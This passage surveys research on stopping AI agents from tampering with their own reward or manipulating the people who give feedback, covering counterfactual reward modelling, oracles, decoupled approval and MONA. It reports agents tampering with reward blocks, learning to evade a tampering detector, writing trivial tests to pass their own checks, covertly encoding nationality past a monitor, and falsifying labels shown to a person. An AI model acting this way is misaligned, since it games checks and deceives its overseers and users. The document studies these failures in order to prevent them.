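But a default policy of giving a dose and then asking would produce a yes, and the agent would supply heroin to everyone. The decision now depends on the default policy instead of the prior over human psychology. That is probably an improvement, since designers can inspect a policy more easily than a prior. But the method doesn't explain why the answer before the drug is the one that counts. It also doesn't protect people from anyone other than the agent. If a dealer had already given the person heroin, even a default policy of asking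 first would produce a yes.

### The child in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the formula in a small simulation of the child and its parents. The agent moves on a grid four squares wide and three high. From the agent's starting point, money is one square north, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west, and the mother two squares east. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and only the first answer counts.

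Reaching the money is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, and reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor's. Every move subtracts 0.1. An agent that hasn't asked either parent assigns equal probability to the two reward functions.

The standard agent uses this learning process unchanged. The counterfactual agent uses the version given by the formula, with a default policy of walking east to the mother, so its correct reward function is always the one she would name. Both agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates through trial and error how much reward each action leads to. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the training 1,000 times for each of four priors. The table shows the values of the policies the agents learned, with the mother's answer first in each pair.

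| Possible answers | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent, by its own score | Standard agent, by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker, doctor | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Doctor, doctor | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| All four pairs equally likely | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| Both banker or both doctor, equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent also knows what the mother will say, but its reward function doesn't become the banker's until she has said it, so it wastes four moves walking to her and back before taking the money.

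When both parents are certain to say "doctor", the counterfactual agent goes straight to the stethoscope. The standard agent would get little reward after hearing the answer, so it avoids both parents and takes the money. It still gives each reward function a probability of ½, so it values this choice at ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the doctor's reward function, which it knows either parent would name, the choice is worth −0.1 because the money earns nothing and the move loses 0.1.

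When all four pairs are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. It expects 9.7 if he says "banker" and 0.7 if he says "doctor", an average of 5.2. The counterfactual agent walks to the mother and expects 5.0. Judged by the mother's answer, the standard agent gets 9.7 or 0.7 when the parents agree and −0.3 when they disagree, so its true average is 2.45.

If the parents always agree, both agents ask the father. The counterfactual agent only needs to find out what its default policy would have revealed, without having to follow it, and the father's answer gives the same information in two fewer moves. The agent also won't ask if asking takes too many moves. When all four pairs are equally likely, asking the mother is worth 5.0 to it and going straight for the money is worth 4.9. If she were one square further away, asking her would be worth 4.8, and the agent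 would go straight for the money.

The "true" scores in the table assume that the mother is right, because the default policy is to ask her. If the default were to ask the father, the standard agent's 5.2 in the third row would also be its true score. In the first row, the counterfactual agent would have a true score of 0.9 for fetching the stethoscope, and the standard agent would have −0.5 for going to the mother and the money. So the experiment shows that the formula stops the agent from asking pointless questions and from staying ignorant when that is convenient, but not that it finds the right career. The researchers also supplied the list of possible families and the rule for what each answer means. Outside a gridworld, the agent would have to work out for itself what the mother would have said.

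### Choosing a default policy

Everitt and colleagues suggest training the default policy in an isolated simulation until it is reasonably competent, but no better than a human. A more cautious choice is to do nothing, as in the envelope example, but a policy that does little gives the reward model little to learn from. If a household robot's default is to stand still, it never asks its owner about the old letters in the attic, and the reward model can only infer whether they are rubbish from whatever else the owner would have said.

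A default policy that asked about everything would fill these gaps, but every question it asked could influence the owner. Designers would have to know which questions are safe and how to word them. If they knew this, they could ask the questions themselves and seal the answers in an envelope before switching the agent on. The best reason to use the counterfactual agent instead is probably that nobody can list in advance every situation that might need an answer, whereas the agent has to imagine only the answers that bear on the plans it is considering. This helps only if the default policy would have reached those situations too.

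Designers also have to decide what to do when the default policy could reach different informants. If the child's default is to pick a parent at random and the parents disagree, the child ends up with the reward ½R_B + ½R_D. Further learning won't change this, because under the formula the mixture is the correct reward.

### Which world to imagine

The agent also needs a causal model, which describes what would have happened if it had acted differently. Accurate predictions of what it will actually see aren't enough. Suppose the default is to ask the mother, who answers by tossing a coin. The child could assume there are two kinds of world, one in which her coin will land on banker and one in which it will land on doctor, or it could assume there is only one kind, in which her answer is random.

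Both models predict "banker" half the time. But suppose the child asks her and hears "banker". If there are two kinds of world, the child learns which kind it is in and adopts R_B. If there is only one, it learns nothing about the world from the answer, and the formula still averages over both ways the coin could have landed, so the child remains evenly divided.

Everitt and colleagues avoid this by using Judea Pearl's account of counterfactuals, in which evidence from the real world also updates beliefs about the imagined one. When the mother's coin lands on banker, the agent assumes that it would have landed the same way under the default policy. The designers want the agent to assume this, but they can't confirm by observation that the assumption is correct, because the child can never ask its question twice in exactly the same circumstances.

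Someone must also define which events count as asking a parent. Armstrong and colleagues connect this to the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols inside a machine get their meaning from things in the world, and they leave it unsolved. In the gridworld, asking means entering a square. In a house, the agent would have to decide whether a nod or a recording of the mother's voice counts.

The counterfactual method makes a bad definition harder to exploit. An agent gains nothing by building a fake mother that says "banker", because the default policy wouldn't have built one. But if the definition picks out the wrong person from the start, the agent will still work out what that person would have said.

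### Corrections that nobody would have made

Suppose the robot whose default is to stand still starts throwing out the old letters, and its owner shouts at it to stop. Under the default policy the letters would still be in the attic, so the owner wouldn't have shouted. The shout may teach the robot how much the owner values letters, but it isn't one of the answers that determine the robot's reward function. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction that people wouldn't have made under the default policy.

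The most serious practical objection to the method seems to be that people often discover what they want by watching an agent do something else, but the method separates the agent's goal from what the agent did. Designers can't simply remove this separation, because it also prevents the agent from manipulating its goal.

Like the agent that infers θ directly, the counterfactual agent has a reason to keep its users able to answer, and to hesitate before doing anything hard to reverse. Everitt and colleagues would also let users replace the whole learning process. The agent would ignore that possibility when it plans, as they proposed for edits to the answer model. If the imagined answers turned out badly, users could switch the agent to a process that always returns its current reward function, and then edit that function directly.

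### Answers that nobody reads

A related design applies counterfactuals to an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. An oracle can still affect the world if people act on its answers, so it may have an incentive to give a self-fulfilling answer or one that persuades people to release it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads its answer.

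After the oracle answers, a random event E occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before people read what it said. Suppose the question is about a number F, such as a company's profit, the oracle answers o, and the penalty is the square of the error. The expected reward is then

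P(E) × E[−(F − o)² | E]

which is highest when o = E[F | E]. The oracle's best answer is therefore the average value F would have if nobody read the answer. Even if some message would persuade people to release it, sending that message earns nothing, because the only rewarded answers are the ones that nobody sees.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on predictions that nobody read, but not on those that people read. For a company that would have made 6 if nobody had read the prediction, the network correctly predicts 6, but publishing that prediction raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. To come true when published, the prediction would have had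 to be 10.5.

The hidden answers give the oracle an advantage over counterfactual reward modelling because the imagined situation sometimes really happens, so the oracle can learn from the results instead of working out what would have happened. A designer could get a similar advantage by sometimes running the default policy and recording the human's answers, but the agent would still have to predict what a particular person would have said on a particular occasion.

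The oracle example also shows more clearly why the agent has no incentive to manipulate. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the real world beside the world in which nobody reads the oracle's answer, as Everitt and colleagues do for reward modelling. No path in the diagram leads from the real world to the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to make its predictions come true.

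People can still spoil the imagined situation by asking a second oracle the same question whenever the first one's answer disappears. The first oracle will then predict a world in which they have read the second one's answer, so Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) discusses the same difficulty for an oracle that uses a causal model to plan as if its screen had stayed blank. The questions must also have answers that the automatic system can measure. To ask whether a medical treatment will work, people must be prepared to test it even when they never see the oracle's prediction.

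Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions altogether. A person who asks what will happen "assuming I never learn this answer" is about to learn it, so the answer doesn't apply to their actual situation whenever the outcome depends on what they believe. In the company example, the predicted profit is 6 but the actual profit is 7.8.

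Heitzig would instead have the oracle predict what will happen once people have read its answer. Several answers may then be correct. If a start-up's investors will read the forecast, announcing a 10% chance of success might make that forecast true, but so might announcing a 90% chance. An oracle that picks one is therefore choosing the company's chance of success. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, using a mathematical rule fixed in advance to determine which set.

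The objection also applies, to some extent, to counterfactual reward modelling. If an agent gives its user accurate information and the user then changes their mind for good reasons, the answer from the imagined world is out of date. But if the agent used the new answer instead, it would again have some influence over its own goal. Counterfactual reward modelling gives up good influence in order to exclude bad influence, whereas Heitzig accepts that answers will influence the world and tries only to remove the oracle's choice among them.

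In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent design related to the oracle, and partly credit the idea to earlier work on counterfactual disconnection. They would train a predictor on a fixed set of data, so that the consequences of its answers never affect its training. They prove that, under assumptions about the training and about how rare dangerous predictors are, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous one.

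Their predictor would record most statements as claims that somebody made. Its data would contain "the fool said that the rock is good", and the predictor would have to infer whether the rock is good. This avoids taking approval at face value, but the inference still depends on the predictor's prior and its data about fools. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting raw text into such claims must achieve, but don't provide a finished algorithm.

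### Leaving part of the world out of the plan

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise counterfactual reward modelling. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward function for and easy to manipulate harmfully, as a person's political beliefs might be. They want an agent that doesn't use the delicate part as a means to its ends. The agent evaluates an action by predicting the action's effects on everything else as usual, but assuming the delicate part develops as it would have under a default action.

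In the simplest example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 and the short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and have the agent score its plans as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way.

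The agent still responds to the real world. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent notices that the path is clear and takes the short way. In tests where the agent acted at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took advantage of the clear path.

Counterfactual reward modelling is the special case in which the delicate part is the agent's own reward function. Another special case is the agent in the example of the expert and the fool, which plans by its current estimate. That agent assumes its reward function will stay as it is now, while the counterfactual agent assumes it will become what the default policy would have made it. Farquhar and colleagues consider simulating a default policy the most principled choice. They see holding the delicate part fixed as a rough substitute for when designers can't do that.

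They also tested the idea on simulated recommendation systems, which choose articles for ten types of users. Users become more loyal when they click on an article, and more interested in whatever topics they see. A system can therefore score well by making its users more predictable. The researchers treated the users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as acceptable to influence. Over 100 repetitions, three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Simulating a default policy, which here recommended articles at random, worked slightly better than the two simpler methods.

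The drift slowed but didn't stop. Even random recommendations changed what users liked, because in this simulation people always come to like what they see. Removing an agent's incentive to influence something makes the agent safe only if that thing is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say that earlier proposals, including counterfactual reward modelling, assumed stability without acknowledging it, and that stability is hard to prove. In reward learning, an agent with no incentive to change its user's answers is therefore safe only if it is also unlikely to change them harmfully by accident.

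The general method also needs a causal model. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't measure how much of an action's effect passes through the delicate part, except for effects over a single time step, so designers have to make further assumptions or work in a simulator. They also have to decide what counts as delicate, which is partly an ethical decision.

Researchers do not seem to have published any test or practical use of counterfactual reward modelling with a default policy in 2025 or 2026. The word "counterfactual" has become common in work on reward models, but usually with another meaning. *DynaCF* (2026) makes small surface changes to a chatbot's response, but keeps its main content, to stop a reward model from relying on superficial features. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite a response to remove a feature, such as its tone or level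 of detail, as part of explaining what a reward model prefers. Both methods vary the response that the reward model judges, without addressing how people would have answered if the agent had behaved differently beforehand, so neither tests whether a default policy can prevent feedback tampering.

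## Asking about actions the agent did not take

A CIRL agent can settle on the wrong goal even if it never tampers with anything and the human behaves sensibly. Tom Everitt's *CIRL Wireheading* (2017) gives an example with two states. The human prefers the good state to the bad one. In the bad state, the agent's sensors are faulty, and whenever the human tries to leave, the agent sees them trying to stay. At each step, the agent can pick the next state itself or let the human decide. It first lets the human decide, sees them appear to choose the bad state, and from then on keeps them both there.

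The agent in the example uses its observations only as evidence and does not try to fool itself, but it ends up as badly off as an agent that does. Everitt was answering the argument that using observations only as evidence keeps a CIRL agent from wireheading, which means seizing control of its own reward signal.

### Why the good state doesn't correct the mistake

An agent that knew how well the human's actions work might notice that someone who keeps trying to stay leaves rather often. The formal version of the example, published the same year by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, closes this gap by leaving the agent unsure how well those actions work. Two explanations then fit everything that happens in the bad state:

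| Explanation | What the human does | What the agent sees | How often they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human prefers the good state, and the sensors are faulty | tries to leave | an attempt to stay | half the time |
| The human prefers the bad state, and the sensors work | tries to stay | an attempt to stay | half the time |

As in the heroin case, no amount of evidence can distinguish between these explanations. An agent that starts 90% sure that its sensors work therefore concludes that the human probably likes the bad state, and stays in it forever.

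The sensors work perfectly in the good state, but nothing the human does there can lead to the bad state. Their actions in the good state therefore don't show which state they prefer, and all the evidence comes from the bad state, where the agent misreads it. A commenter asked whether the real problem was that the agent could enter the bad state and the human couldn't. Everitt didn't think so, since the agent might also arrive there by chance. The example only requires that the agent can insist on staying there.

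Armstrong objected in the comments to putting the fault in the agent's perception. If the human acts perfectly on their preferences and the agent sees this correctly, the agent will learn the right values, so an example of failure has to drop one of these conditions. Armstrong would have dropped the human's perfect behaviour. For instance, a simple automated system might choose the human's action in the bad state, which is an easy programming mistake to make, and the agent doesn't deeply understand how such a system differs from a person. Everitt replied that one could model a human influenced by drugs or propaganda in much the same way, but preferred the faulty sensor because it doesn't require an irrational human. Such a fault is also realistic, since neural networks are known to misread inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool them.

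The agent's reasoning is the same whoever is right, because its answer model is wrong in one state and it can't detect the error. But the remedy depends heavily on whether the problem is a faulty sensor or a drugged person. A faulty sensor stays behind when the agent moves elsewhere, while a drugged person's answers remain distorted.

### Checking a state from outside

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues treat the example as one case of a general problem. They extend the usual description of a decision problem with a corruption function, which turns the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes there. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

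Everitt and colleagues prove that if rewards can be corrupted in any way, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half the largest loss any agent could suffer. The robot might suspect the shower and bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes could be the corrupt one. Everitt and colleagues also construct easier problems, with few corrupt states and many good ones, in which a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward purely as evidence about the true reward still does almost as badly as possible. Such an agent works out which observed reward best indicates a high true reward, then goes to a state where it observes that reward, even though that state may be corrupt. They name CIRL as one approach to building such agents.

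The agent does much better if it can learn about a state while it is in a different one. Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt. An ordinary reinforcement learner sees a reward of 0 in state 1 and a reward of 1 in state 2. Either observation could be false, so the true values could be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1. If the agent can instead observe the values of both states from each state, and sees 0 and 1 both times, the true values must be 0 and 1, because any other values would mean that both states are corrupt.

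In general, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the value of any state it can observe from more than 2q states, because the accurate reports will outnumber the false ones. Observing it from a single state is also enough if that state is known to be safe. The showering robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should be in the shower, or its designers could evaluate its behaviour back in the laboratory. Inverse reinforcement learning, including CIRL, does less well by this standard because the human's actions mainly give information about states the human can soon reach.

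Where such checks aren't available, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent pick randomly among the states that look good enough, instead of going to the one that looks best. In a gridworld of 25 tiles, one of them corrupt, a standard learner observed an average reward of 0.92, but its true reward was below 0.01. The randomising agent's true reward averaged between 0.67 and 0.77. This method works only if good states are much more common than corrupt ones that look good.

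### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to actions. The agent learns from approval, a score for how much the informant would like it to take a given action in its current state. The score already reflects the action's long-term consequences, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval now, which is called myopic optimisation.

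The agent could describe each action to the informant and wait for a score before doing anything. This would be safe because an action could never influence its own score, but the informant would have to keep up with every step the agent takes. Decoupled approval achieves something similar without the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It executes one, asks for approval of the other, and learns only from that answer.

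Uesato and colleagues' smallest test problem shows the effect. The agent can work, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0. But tampering adds 10 to the score the agent receives on that step, no matter which action it asked about.

| Action executed | Action asked about | Score received |
|---|---|---|
| work | work | 1 |
| work | tamper | 0 |
| tamper | work | 11 |
| tamper | tamper | 10 |

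An ordinary learner always asks about the action it has just executed, so it sees only the first and last rows and learns that tampering is worth 10 and work is worth 1. Suppose a decoupled learner currently chooses each action half the time. The scores it receives average 6 when it asks about work and 5 when it asks about tampering. Both averages are 5 too high, but the difference between them is correct, so the agent learns to work.

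The general argument is short. Let π(k | s) be the probability that the policy chooses action k in state s, let δ(s, k) be the true approval of k, and let c be the distortion caused by the executed action. A policy gradient algorithm changes the policy after each answer by an amount proportional to the score times ∇ log π(k | s), which is the direction that makes k more likely. The average change is proportional to

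E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The distortion splits off as a separate product because c depends only on the executed action, and the agent drew that action independently of k. The last factor is zero, because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1:

E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σ_k π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ_k ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

So the average change is the same as it would be without distortion, however large c is. The informant doesn't have to recognise or punish tampering. Because the random draw separates the answer from the action, the agent also doesn't need a causal model of what people would have said under a default policy, as it does in counterfactual reward modelling.

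However, the independence has to hold over the whole of training, and it can fail even when the two draws are independent at every step. Uesato and colleagues also built a Q-learning version of the agent. In periods when this agent favours tampering, it tampers more and also asks about tampering more, so high scores tend to coincide with questions about tampering. Giving more weight to the answers to rarely asked questions corrects this. With the correction, the agent favoured work more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs on the small problem, compared with 15 runs without it.

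### A distortion that depends on the question

The derivation assumes that the executed action shifts every answer by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real situations. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the score only when the question is about that action.

Armstrong's heroin example is such a case. A person who has been given heroin says yes to more of it, but presumably doesn't become more enthusiastic about everything else the agent might do. If tampering adds 10 only to the scores for questions about tampering, the third score in the table drops from 11 to 1. When the agent tampers with probability q, the average score is then 1 for questions about work and 10q for questions about tampering. The agent learns to tamper if q is above one tenth and learns to stop if q is below it.

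That is still better than an ordinary learner, which would learn to tamper however rarely it did so at first. It also fits Uesato and colleagues' suggestion, which they did not prove, that the method may tolerate self-aggrandising actions as long as the agent rarely chooses them. But an agent whose initial policy was learned some other way, such as by imitating people who flatter one another, might tamper too often at the start for the method to work.

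The method also relies on accurate approval. Accurate approval is harder to give under decoupling, because the informant must judge an action without seeing what happens when the agent takes it.

### Blocks that hold the score

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulator designed for studying tampering (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, *REALab*, 2020). In most simulators, the agent's actions can't affect the channel that delivers its reward. In REALab, the score is the distance between two blocks in the same 3D world as the agent, which can push or throw them. Moving one block falsifies the next score, and moving the other falsifies all later scores.

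The main task was to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1. A large apple, worth 10, ended the episode when taken and lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. The approval came from a neural network that had learned the task with secure rewards and was not designed to discourage tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed scores ever differed by more than 10.

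| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

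Even the agent with secure rewards, which had nothing to gain from the blocks, disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so decoupled policy gradients did as well as one could hope. But most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from switching to approval and myopic optimisation, before decoupling was added. The myopic agents without decoupling tampered when they came across a block on the way to an apple, but didn't seek blocks out. In a second task, where the approving network had learned to discourage tampering, the policy gradient agents tampered in 1% of episodes with or without decoupling.

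The penalty for detected tampering failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. The detector had caught every tampering episode by an agent trained without it. The agent trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results are from 2020, with two training runs per agent and no human informant. Uesato and colleagues say that the assumption behind the derivation doesn't hold in REALab, so the low tampering rates suggest that the method can tolerate some departure from it. They don't show whether it could tolerate the ways in which people depart from it. Kumar and colleagues intend the blocks to stand for the user of an automated assistant, whose preferences the assistant might change to make them easier to satisfy. Such changes seem unlikely to affect the user's answers to every question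 equally.

### Short-sighted agents and far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, kept the myopic half of this design and left out the second draw. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and Rohin Shah is its senior author. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses each action to maximise the sum of all its later rewards. Under MONA, it maximises only

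r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer can be a person or another model. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer. If an early step pays off only because it corrupts a later evaluation, the agent gets no credit for it.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both the same feedback.

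In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code to be graded on those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The agent trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests and higher on a separate set it hadn't written.

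In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The agent trained with MONA scored about as well as finances alone allow, and the swap did not affect its performance.

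The third was a small gridworld called Camera Dropbox, where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The ordinary agent used one box to block the camera and then pushed both into the hole, while MONA's agent pushed in one and stopped.

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues also tried replacing the overseer's opinion of the summary with the reward a fixed copy of the model earned when it used the summary to decide on the loan. The agent soon learned to sway the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality influenced the decisions again. They conclude that approval should reflect whether a plan seems good to the overseer, regardless of how it turns out. But an overseer who never looks at results can't reward a good strategy that they don't understand. Farquhar and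 colleagues therefore didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to test the effect of imperfect approval. In the MONA team's released data, the ordinary agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of episodes, while MONA's agent never did and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath replaced the perfect approval with scores from simple learned classifiers. The best resulting agent never exploited the camera either, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. It had trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with around a million in the original experiment, and Heath points out that an agent that can't do the task has little opportunity to cheat at it. We therefore don't yet know whether learned approval would prevent cheating under full training.

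MONA does not protect against tricks that take a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that immediately gets a good rating for agreeing with what the user already believes. They show that the agent loses its incentive to influence later approvals but keeps its incentive to influence the present one, for instance by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. An agent trained this way would have no reason to spend a week influencing someone before asking them a question, but it could still word the question to make them say yes.

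## An assistant that hides information to learn a preference

An agent can have a reason to control what a person sees even if it shares the person's goal, models them correctly and gains nothing from one answer over another, unlike a chatbot that words its question to get a yes. Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* for games in which neither player sees the whole world.

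In the original game, both players see the current state. In a partially observable assistance game, each player instead receives an observation that depends on the state and both players' latest actions, so the agent can change what the human observes. The rest of the game is the same.

An action is observation-interfering if the agent could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but gave the human a more informative signal. To compare two signals, let P(· | s) and P̂(· | s) be the probabilities of what the human would observe in state s under each. The second signal is at most as informative as the first if there is a rule F, which may involve rolling dice, such that for every state s

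if X ~ P(· | s), then F(X) ~ P̂(· | s)

One signal is at least as informative as another if someone who had only the first could produce the second from it without knowing the state. If the reverse is impossible, the first is strictly more informative. A thermometer reading is strictly more informative than the word "warm", because you can choose the word from the reading but can't recover the reading from the word. False signals also count as interference, since anyone who can read a true label could write the false one.

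### A false label that works as a question

Someone wants to run a job on a computing cluster and has to pick one of two machines. Some machines specialise in graphics processors (GPUs) and others in ordinary processors (CPUs) made by AMD or Intel. The person has a strong preference between GPU and CPU and a weak one between AMD and Intel. The agent knows neither preference, and will later have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for the person.

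Today both machines are CPU machines, one from each maker. The person's choice is worth 1 if they get the make they prefer and 0 otherwise. The agent's later choice is worth 10 if right and 0 if wrong. Suppose the agent considers each preference equally likely. If it displays the true specifications, the person picks their preferred make and gets 1, but the agent learns nothing about GPUs and is right half the time later. If it makes one machine look like a GPU machine, the person's choice reveals whether they prefer GPU machines. They get their preferred make only half the time, but the agent's later choice is always right.

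| What happens | Value now | Value later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True display, person picks their favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| False GPU label, person picks their apparent favourite | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True display, person uses the choice as a code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| True display, person also states their preference | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The false label gets the person to reveal their preference without knowing it. The agent needs this trick because the person picks whatever is best for them immediately. Emmons and colleagues prove that in every optimal pair of policies for this game, either the person does not act this way or the agent interferes. Letting the agent send messages doesn't help, because the person has the missing information.

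In the third row, the person sees the true specifications and picks the first machine to mean "I prefer GPUs" and the second to mean "I prefer CPUs". Emmons and colleagues find this implausible because the person and the assistant would have to agree on the code, and the person would have to ignore which machine they want. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' algorithms could produce such a code, but only if the human also follows a learning algorithm.

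The last row is the best of the four. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both players can tell each other everything they know, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant does not interfere with observations, and the human can act on immediate outcomes and take observations at face value.

Emmons and colleagues say the agent could reasonably ask the person about one decision, but that asking would be a burden if it had many to make. With the figures above, the false label is better than asking only if the burden of the question exceeds 0.5. One answer about GPUs would also apply to many later jobs, so the case for hiding information seems weak here. It is stronger when each decision depends on a different preference.

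The agent could also arrange a real choice between a GPU machine and a CPU machine. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that similarly steers a person towards situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. In a cooking task with up to 30 possible meals, it plans several steps ahead and balances making progress on the meal against learning which meal the person wants. It identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the methods it was compared with. The robot has to start with a list of possible goals, but it doesn't have to falsify anything the person sees.

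### A list with versions missing

Interference can be necessary even when the human plays optimally. Suppose a person asks an agent which of ten versions of a software package are available. Only the agent knows which versions are compatible with the person's other software, and it can communicate only by removing versions from the list. Installing a compatible version is worth 1, and any other outcome is worth 0.

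If four versions are available and one is compatible, a person choosing from the full list gets it right a quarter of the time. If the agent hides the three incompatible versions, the person always gets it right, even without knowing that anything is missing. Showing the full list is the only one of the agent's 2¹⁰ = 1,024 actions that doesn't interfere, and every optimal pair of policies involves some interference.

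The agent hides versions here because it knows something the person doesn't. If the human sees everything the agent sees, some optimal pair has no interference. To prove this, Emmons and colleagues start with an optimal pair in which the agent interferes, and replace the interfering action with the more informative one. The human can then apply the rule F to what they see and act on the result, so the pair gets the same reward. This argument fails for the software list, because the person can't shorten the list themselves without knowing which versions are incompatible. If the agent can tell them, it again has no need to interfere.

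An agent with no private information may even have a reason to reveal its own failures. In another example, the agent can switch on a log before it tries to install some software. The installation works half the time, and the log would show the person whether it did. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without the log, running it is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and gets 0. With the log, they run it only after a success and get 0.5 on average. The agent therefore switches on the log, whereas a system trained to get good ratings might leave it off.

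### Free information and two decision-makers

These results seem to conflict with a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, the rule from the off-switch game that free information never hurts a decision-maker on average. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, set out the proof before disputing some of its premises. Someone who decides without looking has to choose one act for every possible answer. Someone who looks first can choose the best act for each answer, or the same act every time if that is best. So

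Σ_p max_a Σ_h P(h, p) a(h) ≥ max_a Σ_p Σ_h P(h, p) a(h)

where p is what the person might learn, h is the fact that matters, and a(h) is the value of act a if h is true.

The proof assumes that looking doesn't affect anything else that the success of the acts depends on. This assumption fails on the cluster because seeing the true specifications changes which machine the person picks, and therefore what the agent learns and does later. The person gains 0.5 from the information now and loses 5 on the later job.

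The software list is consistent with the theorem for another reason. The full list is more informative only if we ignore how the agent decides what to remove. A person who knows that the agent removes exactly the incompatible versions can tell from the short list which versions will work, which the full list doesn't show. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition of interference, which compares whole policies and counts what the human can infer from knowing the agent's policy. They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies without interference in this second sense.

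This extends Good's theorem to two players with a shared goal. More information can hurt only if the human doesn't use it in the way that is best for the pair. On the cluster, the false label is interference under both definitions, but a pair using the code would do equally well without the label.

### Careless choices when little is at stake

The Boltzmann model describes a human who makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings for a command. The better setting is worth either 7 or 1, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. The agent can show them the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better.

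If one setting appears to be worth v more than the other, the person picks it with probability

e^(βv) / (e^(βv) + 1)

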